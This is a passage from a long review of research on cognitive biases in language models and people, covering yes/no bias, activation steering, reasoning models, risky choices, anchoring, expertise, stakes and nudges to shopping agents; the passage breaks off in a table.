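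Braun's counts don't support that conclusion. A consistent model should give opposite answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half its answers across the two questions should be "no". The share was 51% for GPT-4o but between 35% and 40% for the other four models, which leaned towards "yes" on this measure. Braun finds a rise in "no" because he compares the answers to "Do you disagree?" with how often the model had chosen the second neutral option, but "no" to that question corresponds to the first option.

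Tests on newer models also show no single tendency. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at various reasoning settings. He varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action and whether "yes" or "no" came first. In other prompts, he replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This let him distinguish a bias towards a word from a bias towards its position, and both from a bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

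Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", out of a maximum of 1, with 0.70 coming from the word and 0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes/no test. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, so its bias favoured affirming a proposal, not the word "yes". Only particular models lean towards "no", but all 23 combinations of model and setting showed at least one such bias, so the more general problem is that the form of a question affects the verdict.

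### Signs of bias inside the model

Researchers can also look for biases in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. In *CogBias*, Fan Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in their advice about a mental shortcut. For example, one prompt said that items listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other said that order is no guide to quality. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which prompt the model had read, and it was right 97.8% of the time.

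This is weaker evidence of an internal bias than it seems, because the probe separated two kinds of advice, not biased answers from unbiased ones. It could have succeeded by detecting what the advice meant. An earlier probe in the same project scored above 99% because it detected whether a prompt contained an instruction to avoid bias. The new prompts removed that clue but still contained different advice.

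A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Huang and colleagues replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − αv,

where v is the average difference between activations for the two kinds of prompt and α sets the strength of the change. This method, called activation steering, reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, changes in random directions worked nearly as well, with the learned directions achieving only a 1.6% greater reduction. A direction learned for one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, not from removing a specific bias. Steering against biases of judgement also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 ability tests by 19 percentage points, though it cost Llama less than one.

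Huang and colleagues also suggest a link between where a bias comes from and how easy it is to remove. A warning in the prompt greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, but it slightly worsened judgement biases such as anchoring. They interpret the first-option habit as a shallow product of later training and the judgement biases as deeper. They didn't test any model before and after that training, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

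### Origin and preference

The best-supported account is that the human text used in pretraining is the main source of the human-like biases, and that later training strengthens, weakens or redirects them. Later training can also add distortions that people don't share, as the yes/no results for Llama 3.1 show. The evidence for pretraining as the main source comes mostly from small models, so later stages might account for more of the biases in newer models trained with more reinforcement learning.

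Finding that a model's biases come from human text would not settle whether the model has preferences, because a disposition learned from people can still be a goal if it holds across varied circumstances.

A bias that arises later in training isn't necessarily a preference either. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 acquired its tendency to say "no" and its bias toward inaction after pretraining, so neither can simply be copied from the pretraining text. The tendency to say "no" doesn't favour any outcome, since it counts against leaving the call in one question and against staying on it in the other. A bias toward inaction that remains after averaging both wordings does favour an outcome, so it could be a goal. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the model still favours inaction when it carries out a task rather than just giving advice.

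## Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the biases

A common explanation of human biases is that people answer before they have thought a problem through. If that is right, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers should show fewer biases. Reasoning models do avoid many familiar mistakes, but there is much less evidence that they are unaffected by whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses.

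### The bat and the ball

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

This is one of three problems in the cognitive reflection test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In another, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, though many people say 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covers half the lake. The answer is day 47, but the tempting answer is day 24.

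Dual-process theory explains these mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, describe System 1 as fast, automatic and reliant on mental shortcuts, and System 2 as slow, effortful and less prone to bias. On this account, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and people give that answer if they don't use System 2 to check it.

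The theory has critics. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, argue that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem often do so intuitively, so a correct answer doesn't show that someone thought slowly. Gerd Gigerenzer and others think we should judge a way of deciding by how well it suits the situations people normally face, whereas these problems are designed to mislead. For example, a listener who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark has missed that it was Noah, but letting small slips pass keeps conversations moving.

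Reflection doesn't correct every bias either. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) showed people arguments for and against the independence axiom, a rule of expected utility theory that people should ignore whatever two options have in common. Many still made choices that broke the rule. McKenzie and colleagues' participants likewise rated their own switching on the disease problem as somewhat reasonable.

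We should expect reasoning to be better at removing arithmetic mistakes than inconsistent preferences. People who check the answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem will find that the prices don't add up, but they may reconsider a risky choice and find nothing wrong with it by their own standards.

### How the intuitive errors came and went

Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 new problems, 50 modelled on each of Frederick's three, and gave them to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a temperature of 0. They also tested 455 people on a random selection of the problems. The table lists results for four of the models and separates the tempting wrong answer from other errors.

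| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Early models made odd errors, later ones made human-like errors, and still later ones answered correctly. Davinci-003 made the human mistake more often than people did, but ChatGPT largely avoided it. Size probably doesn't explain this last change, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further.

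ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote out some working in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%, while the earlier model davinci-003 wrote none. To test whether the working mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues instructed davinci-003 to use algebra. Its tempting errors fell from 80% to 29% of answers, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often made a different mistake.

The researchers then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. Written steps had helped the older model avoid the trap, but they made little difference to the ChatGPT models' accuracy.

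### Memorised problems

A model trained on the bat-and-ball problem and its solution can answer it from memory, so Hagendorff and colleagues changed the objects and numbers. A model can't solve the changed versions by repeating "5 cents", but it could still use a memorized method.

By placing solved examples before each question, they also showed how quickly a model can pick up such a method. Davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples of the machine problem, and from 12% to 92% after seven of the lily-pad problem. Its accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem rose more slowly, to about 78% after 30 examples. The methods are short. A model can solve the machine problem by repeating the time given in the question, the lily-pad problem by subtracting one day, and the bat-and-ball problem by subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result. ChatGPT may have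 learned these methods from similar problems in its training.

On 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88%, compared with 18% for davinci-003 and 26% for people. Learned methods are a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's results here, because the questions vary too much to share a simple method.

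A stricter test changes a famous problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) did this with the Monty Hall problem in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* In the original problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching to the remaining door.

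In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep", which is the prize the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. If the game were played 600 times, the contestant would pick the golden sheep first in about 200 games, and the host would always reveal the ordinary sheep. The contestant would pick the car first in another 200, and the host would reveal the ordinary sheep in half of those. In the remaining 200, the contestant would pick the ordinary sheep, so the host couldn't reveal it. The host would therefore reveal the ordinary sheep in about 300 games, and the contestant would win 200 of them by staying. Several models nevertheless recommended switching.

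Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with reasoning on and off. Accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the classic puzzles but fell by more than 20% on average when the same structure was presented in a new story. Harder wording may explain some of the drop. But some stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the new story, so the test may understate how much they depend on familiar text.

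Average accuracy across all sixteen configurations was 96% on textbook probability exercises but only 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. Models generally did better on the counterintuitive problems with reasoning on, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%. But these problems have correct answers that a model can calculate, while choices between risky options often don't.

### Reasoning models and average payoffs

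In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people in the United States to choose one option from each of three pairs.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

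Each pair also had a loss version, in which the chooser could lose these amounts. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options, whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and whether it stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. That made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times at a temperature of 1.

For each question, they calculated how often each chooser picked a given option, then correlated these shares between choosers. A correlation of 1 means two choosers' shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. One chooser was an imaginary payoff maximiser, which always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

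The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations with the payoff maximiser of 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all below 0.5. Neither group answered much like people, as the highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. The reasoning models were generally further from people than the conversational ones. The same two groups appeared when Ge and colleagues reworded the start of the prompt.

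People's choices correlated only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's, probably because Ge and colleagues chose pairs on which people tend to depart from it. Departing from it isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who values money by its square root would value the certain $3,500 at about 59 and the 80% chance of $5,000 at about 57, so taking the certain money would be consistent with expected utility theory.

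Reversing the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues report a similar result for gain and loss framing, and also found that people were much less sensitive to this framing than conversational models were.

The framing result is misleading because the two versions describe different outcomes, winning $5,000 and losing it, rather than the same options in different words. The consistency measure gives the highest score to anyone who reverses their choice, taking an option when it is a gain and rejecting it when it is a loss. A payoff maximiser does this, and so does someone who takes a certain gain of $3,500 but gambles to avoid a certain loss of $3,500, which is the human pattern that prospect theory was designed to explain.

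A chooser that answers at random also gets a perfect score, because picking each option 50% of the time for gains is the mirror image of doing so for losses. This may partly explain the surprising result for people, whose pooled answers were less decisive than any leading model's and close to random for losses.

The experiment therefore shows that these reasoning models mostly choose the higher average and ignore the order of the options, but not that they would treat "200 saved" and "400 die" alike. Zhang and colleagues' advice questions are more relevant. On those questions, even the model that wrote out its reasoning changed its advice in 21.6% of cases.

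### Mathematical training

Ge and colleagues also compared the conversational versions of open models with versions trained for reasoning. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B were all closer to the payoff maximiser. One of these was Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, so Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

The Olmo 3 developers published intermediate versions, which help narrow down the stage of training involved. The reasoning version already chose much like the payoff maximiser after its first round of training on example answers. Later rounds, including reinforcement learning, made no systematic difference to its choices when the prompt stated the probabilities.

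These comparisons don't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out steps before answering, because models trained on mathematics usually also write more steps. Researchers could separate the two by stopping a reasoning model from writing any steps, as Hagendorff and colleagues did with ChatGPT, and checking whether it still picks the option with the higher average.

The format of the question also mattered. When lists of past payoffs replaced the probabilities, conversational models' choices moved far from those of a payoff maximiser and closer to people's. The leading reasoning models' choices shifted less, but those of most open reasoning models shifted a lot. The consistency of reasoning models seems to depend partly on whether the question states the probabilities.

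The study's main limitation is that it uses only three pairs of options, all about money. It gives precise estimates of how models answer those questions, but little evidence about choices between, say, treatments or careers, which don't come with a number to maximise.

### Anchors in a negotiation

Reasoning models were also less susceptible to anchoring in some price negotiations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from online adverts. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in others they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

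The buyer scored 1 if it paid its target price and 0 if it paid the most it should have accepted. The table shows how far the average score fell when the seller opened with a high price.

| Buyer | Fall without warning | Fall with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For an apartment with a seller's target price of $2,550 and a buyer's target of $1,530, a fall of 0.40 means the buyer pays about $286 more. QwQ resisted the high opening better than Qwen2.5, the model its developers built it from, both with and without the warning. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only with the warning.

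A higher final price can have causes other than anchoring in the buyer. A seller told to start high may also make smaller concessions, and the buyer can learn something from the opening price about what the seller will accept. The reasoning models also got better prices when nobody mentioned a tactic, so they may simply be tougher negotiators.

### Asking a model to think harder

Prompting an ordinary model to reason has worked less well. Lou and Sun told GPT-4 to think step by step, to set out general principles first, or to reflect on its answer and correct it. On questions that included an expert's prediction, its answers shifted by about 89%, 92% and 87% of the distance between the low and high predictions, calculated from the shifts they list. Without these instructions, the figure was about 88%. GPT-4o also continued to follow the predictions.

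This result may be due as much to the questions as to the prompts. If a model has no reason to distrust a forecast, thinking for longer gives it no reason to ignore the forecast. Giving GPT-4 both predictions helped more. In eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and seeing both brought it back almost exactly to that answer.

Avena and colleagues' problems avoid this difficulty because they have correct answers. When the prompt included another model's wrong solution, average accuracy fell 34% relative to the original score. Every configuration did worse with misleading suggestions, and reasoning did not clearly protect against them.

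Another common remedy is to ask for an explanation. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, requesting a one-sentence explanation made most conversational models choose more like a payoff maximiser, but requesting a mathematical explanation often had a smaller effect. Their prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so the models may often have chosen first, in which case the explanation they wrote afterwards couldn't have influenced the choice.

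Bini and colleagues' instruction to act as a rational investor also had little effect. Training a model to reason seems to change its choices more reliably than asking a model without that training to reason.

### How far written steps resemble slow thinking

Hagendorff and colleagues compare a model's written steps to a person's notes. A model produces each fragment of text in a single automatic pass, and each pass uses all the earlier text as input. By writing out steps, the model can therefore split a calculation that is too long for one pass into several short ones.

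The comparison is weaker for checking. In dual-process theory, System 2 is a different kind of process that can overrule System 1. In a language model, the same process writes the intermediate steps, the check and the final answer, so a bias could affect all of them. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning is often not the reasoning that produced its answer. It also cites Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks, which fits the results on money gambles.

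If step-by-step reasoning works like human deliberation, it should make models worse at tasks where deliberation makes people worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six such tasks. Models did worse with written reasoning on three of them: learning statistical patterns without being told the rule, recognising images, and sorting items into categories with exceptions. In the largest reported drop, o1-preview was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o. On the other three tasks, written reasoning made no difference or improved the models' results.

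More recent tests also found mixed effects. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that, on tasks about the letters in words, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate without reasoning in one setting, while reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four easy tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions, where a model could abandon a correct first answer as it reasoned.

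A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Harder problems could explain part of this pattern, because they lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which studied questions about what other people believe, found that limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy, so long reasoning itself must cause some of the errors.

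### A clearer goal or a different way of answering

If reasoning removed a model's framing gap, the model might have had a goal all along, which reasoning let it pursue more accurately. In the earlier logistic formula, outcome sensitivity would then rise or the push from the frame would shrink, but the ranking of the outcomes would stay the same. Alternatively, the model might have learned a new way of answering, such as calculating an average whenever a question contains amounts and probabilities.

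Ge and colleagues found some support for the first interpretation. They fitted a similar formula to each model's choices, with separate numbers for how it valued money, how it weighted probabilities and how decisively it chose. When the prompt stated the probabilities, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-R1 had the same exponent for money (0.86) and almost the same probability weighting (0.82 and 0.81), but very different decisiveness for gains (181 and 832). Taken at face value, these numbers mean that both models rank the options alike and that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, follows the ranking more closely.

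These estimates are too unstable to answer the question. With only three pairs of options, very different values can fit the same choices. For GPT-5.1, the paper gives an exponent of 0.87 in one place and a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35 for the same exponent in another. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted values as precise.

The way Olmo 3 was trained gives some support to the second interpretation. Its developers made the conversational 7B model from an early version of the reasoning model, which already chose much like the payoff maximiser. After they trained it to converse, its choices were less like the maximiser's. If maximising money had been a goal of the earlier model, that goal was partly lost when the way the model answered changed. However, people also make worse financial decisions when they can't write anything down, and we don't conclude that they have stopped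 caring about money.

A better test would compare which option a model favours with and without reasoning. Suppose a model picks the safe programme 90% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording when it answers directly, an average of 65%. If it picks the safe programme every time once it reasons, reasoning may have strengthened an existing preference. If it always picks the gamble, reasoning has probably replaced that preference with something else.

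Researchers could also change what the money is for. If someone needs $3,000 for rent tomorrow, the certain $3,500 covers it, while the 80% chance of $5,000 leaves them short one time in five. A model that only calculates averages would still recommend the gamble. A model that recommends the certain money here, but the gamble when the person doesn't need a minimum sum, would be responding to what the outcomes mean for that person.

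## Whether stakes, expertise and experience remove the biases

The parity argument uses people as its example of biased choosers who still have goals. That example is weak if people are biased only when they answer hypothetical questions. A student deciding what happens to 600 imaginary patients loses nothing by answering carelessly, and might be consistent if real money or real patients depended on the answer. A model that was biased all the time would then have no close human counterpart. People are a much stronger precedent if they stay biased when a lot depends on the choice, or after years of practice.

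### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large payments make people less biased. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions about one bias without a bonus, then two about another bias with a chance of a bonus. In some sessions, chosen at random, the bonus for a correct answer was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a normal sum for a laboratory experiment. In the others it was 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the 12,000 the median student earned in a month.

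The questions covered four biases. Two questions came from the cognitive reflection test, including the bat-and-ball problem. Others tested base-rate neglect by asking how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive mammogram. In the card task, students chose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "even numbers are always green on the back". The researchers wrote an abstract version and a more intuitive version of both the base-rate and card tasks. In the intuitive card task, for example, students checked whether anyone in a bar was drinking underage.

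The table shows the share of correct answers with the small bonus and the change, in percentage points, with the large one.

| Task | Correct, small bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the cognitive reflection test was statistically significant.

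The anchoring task used a number that students could see was arbitrary. Depending on the last digit of their phone number, they entered either the first two digits of their birth year or 100 minus those digits, which gave an anchor of about 20 or about 80. They then said whether light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated the time. With the small bonus, each extra minute in the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 minutes, so the high anchor produced estimates about 30 minutes longer than the low one. With the large bonus, each extra minute raised the average estimate by 0.51 minutes.

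The students did try harder for the large bonus, taking 39% longer to answer. But effort helps only if people can tell what is wrong with their first answer, which is harder for the mammogram question than for the bat-and-ball question. Within each payment level, an extra minute was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in correct answers. The 68 forecasters, who were professional economists and economics students, had expected the large bonus to help much more, predicting on average that it would improve performance by about a quarter.

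### When no answer is correct

Enke and colleagues chose tasks with correct answers, so they didn't test the framing effect, the decoy effect or loss aversion. Payment works differently for those biases. In the disease problem, for example, the two programmes save the same number of people on average, so there is no correct answer to reward.

In the logistic formula from earlier, d is the difference in value between the options. Making the outcomes a hundred times larger multiplies d by about a hundred, but if d is zero, it stays zero and the choice still depends on the wording. In that case, higher stakes could reduce the framing effect only indirectly, for example by making people think longer and notice that the two descriptions are equivalent.

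Higher stakes can also change people's attitude to risk. Enke and colleagues note that behaviour in preference tasks often changes dramatically when payoffs grow. If a large sum made people more cautious under both wordings, the framing gap could shrink even though they remained just as sensitive to wording, as may have happened when language models read the information cards.

The evidence is better on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless answers to hypothetical questions. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money, and the reversals persisted. A 1999 survey by Camerer and Hogarth, which Enke and colleagues quote, concluded that no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality just by raising incentives. That conclusion mostly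 concerns modest payments and doesn't rule out a smaller bias at higher stakes.

### Doctors, judges, philosophers and golfers

Experts have more reason than students to get a decision right, and more practice at it. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, along with patients and graduate students, to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. People chose surgery more often when they were told the chance of living than when they were told the chance of dying. Medical training didn't prevent the effect, although the physicians were choosing for themselves and not treating a patient.

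Legal training doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals a written criminal case and had them throw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. Those who threw a higher number gave longer sentences, even though they knew the number was random. This is stronger evidence of bias than most anchoring tests on language models provide, because the anchor in those tests could be a hint about the answer.

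Philosophers are a stronger test of whether expertise removes framing effects, because many of them know about these effects and value consistency. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem. The philosophers were as susceptible to framing as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did familiarity with framing effects.

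Expertise can still help when it gives people information they would otherwise get from the wording, as it seemed to do for the basketball experts mentioned earlier. Philosophical training gives no such information about a fictional disease. So we should ask whether an expert knows something that makes the wording irrelevant, not just how much training they have.

Most of these experts had nothing at stake, but professional golfers do. A golfer's tournament result depends on the total number of strokes, so every stroke counts equally. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player is expected to need. Missing a putt for par feels like a loss, while missing one for birdie (one stroke under par) feels like a missed gain. In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, Pope and Schweitzer (2011) analysed more than 2.5 million putts and found that players holed birdie putts slightly less often than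 similar putts for par.

The golf result shows that something like loss aversion can persist despite practice, competition and large prizes, but it doesn't show whether large prizes reduce it. Enke and colleagues point out that such field studies don't carefully compare high stakes with ordinary ones. The result also concerns how well players putt, not how they choose between options. The difference is small, which fits the parity argument, because a golfer can show the bias and still be very good at pursuing a low score.

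### Traders who let go

The best-known evidence that experience removes a bias comes from markets for sports cards. People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect and usually explain it by loss aversion. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List describes an experiment at a card show, where he gave each participant one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an object made no difference, about half should have swapped. Nearly half of the professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did.

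Card dealers might swap freely only because they know what cards are worth, so List (2004) used mugs and chocolate bars in *Neoclassical Theory versus Prospect Theory*, a study of more than 375 people. Experienced traders swapped these freely too, even though they didn't normally trade them.

This doesn't prove that experience changed how they weigh losses, because people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, suggested that inexperienced people keep what they have because they are unsure about trading itself and might, for instance, fear a bad deal. After participants had to give away their goods in a few practice exchanges, their reluctance to trade disappeared in a later test, without years of market experience. If that explanation is right, some of what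 looked like loss aversion was unfamiliarity with trading.

### Risks that people learn by living with them

Vignettes give the probabilities, but in everyday life people usually have to learn them from experience. A parent can read the chance of a rare vaccine side effect in a leaflet, while a doctor who has given the vaccine hundreds of times may never have seen the side effect. People tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn from experience. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

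Suppose someone can accept a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, or decline it and get nothing. The gamble loses 0.1 points on average. Its value is about −0.8 under the earlier value function with unadjusted probabilities, so a loss-averse person who reads this description should refuse it. Someone who learns about the gamble by playing it may judge it differently. If they rely on the last five rounds, there is a 59% chance that none of those rounds included the big loss, and the gamble will then look like a sure gain.

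Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, used this gamble and three other pairs of options to compare models with people. Each chooser faced one pair for 100 rounds without knowing the probabilities, and saw the payoffs of both options after each round. The 110 human participants received £0.75 and could win another £0.50, with a higher score improving their chance. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were tested in two formats. In one they had the earlier rounds as a chat history, and in the other each prompt also contained a full record of past choices and payoffs.

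The table gives the share of rounds in which each group chose option B.

| Option A | Option B | People | GPT, chat | GPT, record | Gemini, chat | Gemini, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% chance of +1, otherwise −10 | 71% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 74% |
| 0 | 90% chance of −1, otherwise +10 | 28% | 49% | 33% | 14% | 16% |
| 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 8, winning in the same rounds as A | 91% | 59% | 77% | 67% | 96% |
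| 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 9, winning when A does not | 65% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 61% |

In the first two rows, people and models mostly chose the option with the lower average, as if they were neglecting the rare outcome, and the models often did so more than people. Feedback therefore didn't make either group choose well. In the first row, people did the opposite of what a loss-averse person would do after reading a description of the options.

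The models' averages look similar to people's, but their round-by-round choices differ. The models mostly picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's. The rule also explains the first row, because the gamble pays more than nothing in nine rounds out of ten. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then mostly went back to it.

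People reacted less directly. Those who had avoided the gamble were more likely to try it in the next round after it produced a big loss (58%) than after a small gain (48%). Their sensitivity to a rare event was lowest three rounds later and then rose again, as if they were beginning to expect another. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people searching for patterns, though the game had none.

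A matching rate of errors is therefore poor evidence that a model and a person have the same bias for the same reason. However, the experiment may understate what models can learn, because it required a single-character answer and a model couldn't write out the average payoff of each option before choosing. Both models were small and are now old, and neither was a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found that lists of past payoffs shifted conversational models more than the leading reasoning models, which suggests that newer systems might do better.

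### What a model could have at stake

A person has something at stake when a choice affects something they care about. Describing a prize in a prompt doesn't necessarily give a model a stake, since whether models care about outcomes is part of what the experiments test. A model has a stake if it reliably acts to get more of some outcome, even if it feels nothing.

The easiest way to raise the apparent stakes is to say in the prompt that the decision is important. The model can't check this claim, and people in human writing often take more care with important questions, so more careful answers could be another learned response to wording. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, directly asking the models for effort improved their work, but promising an outcome they ranked highly did not.

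Points in a task are more informative, because researchers can change how many points a model loses by showing a bias and see whether it still shows it. In an experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih, models copied human preferences less often as copying lost them more points. But a model will respond to points only if it is disposed to collect them, and that disposition may come from an instruction to maximise a score.

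The closest equivalent to a human stake for a language model is a consequence of its own actions in an environment that affects whether it can finish its task. If a shopping agent (a model that operates a website for a user) spends too much on the first item, it can't afford the rest of the list. A suitable test would put a persuasive label on an item and gradually raise the item's price. The agent would be responding to consequences if it followed the label when doing so cost 50 cents, but ignored it once the price would prevent it from completing the list. Existing experiments include only parts of this design.

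### Baskets with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game in which suggestions could lower their scores. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing any option. In the game, a player chooses one of several baskets containing prizes worth different numbers of points. The contents are hidden in a table, and in most versions the player loses 2 points for each cell they reveal. Human players had earned one cent for every 30 points, so a typical game was worth about six cents.

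In some rounds, the game offered a default basket, which the player could accept without looking any further. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini always accepted the default. It was the basket with the most prizes in total, so accepting it was usually a good choice, though Cherep and colleagues call this behavior hypersensitivity. Without the offer, GPT-4o mini averaged 143 points, less than the 150 expected from choosing at random, because it spent too many points revealing cells. With the offer, it averaged about 180, slightly more than people's 175 and close to the best possible score of about 184.

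Suggestions were less helpful. At the start of some rounds, the game recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed how many prizes it held of its most common kind. People took this basket 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. People averaged 172 points in these rounds, and the models averaged between 137 and 159. In other rounds, the suggestion came after the player had chosen, and models sometimes gave up their own basket for a worse one. They couldn't always know it was worse, since much of its content was hidden, but they could have paid to find out.

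These results are better evidence of a bias than responses to a vignette, because models often lost a measurable number of points by following the suggestion. Asking the models to reason step by step and showing them examples of human play changed some of their choices but didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges. The models date from early 2025 or before, and points may have been a weak incentive for them. But GPT-4o earned about as many points as people did when there was no nudge, so it was able to pursue them.

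### Agents in a shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in a more realistic setting, a simulated online shop. Each model browsed the shop, compared two products open in separate tabs and put one in the basket. The researchers' software added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the pages. Thirty people chose between the same pairs. For five of the models and for people, the table shows how much more often, on average, a product was chosen when its page had an added line, in percentage points.

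| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
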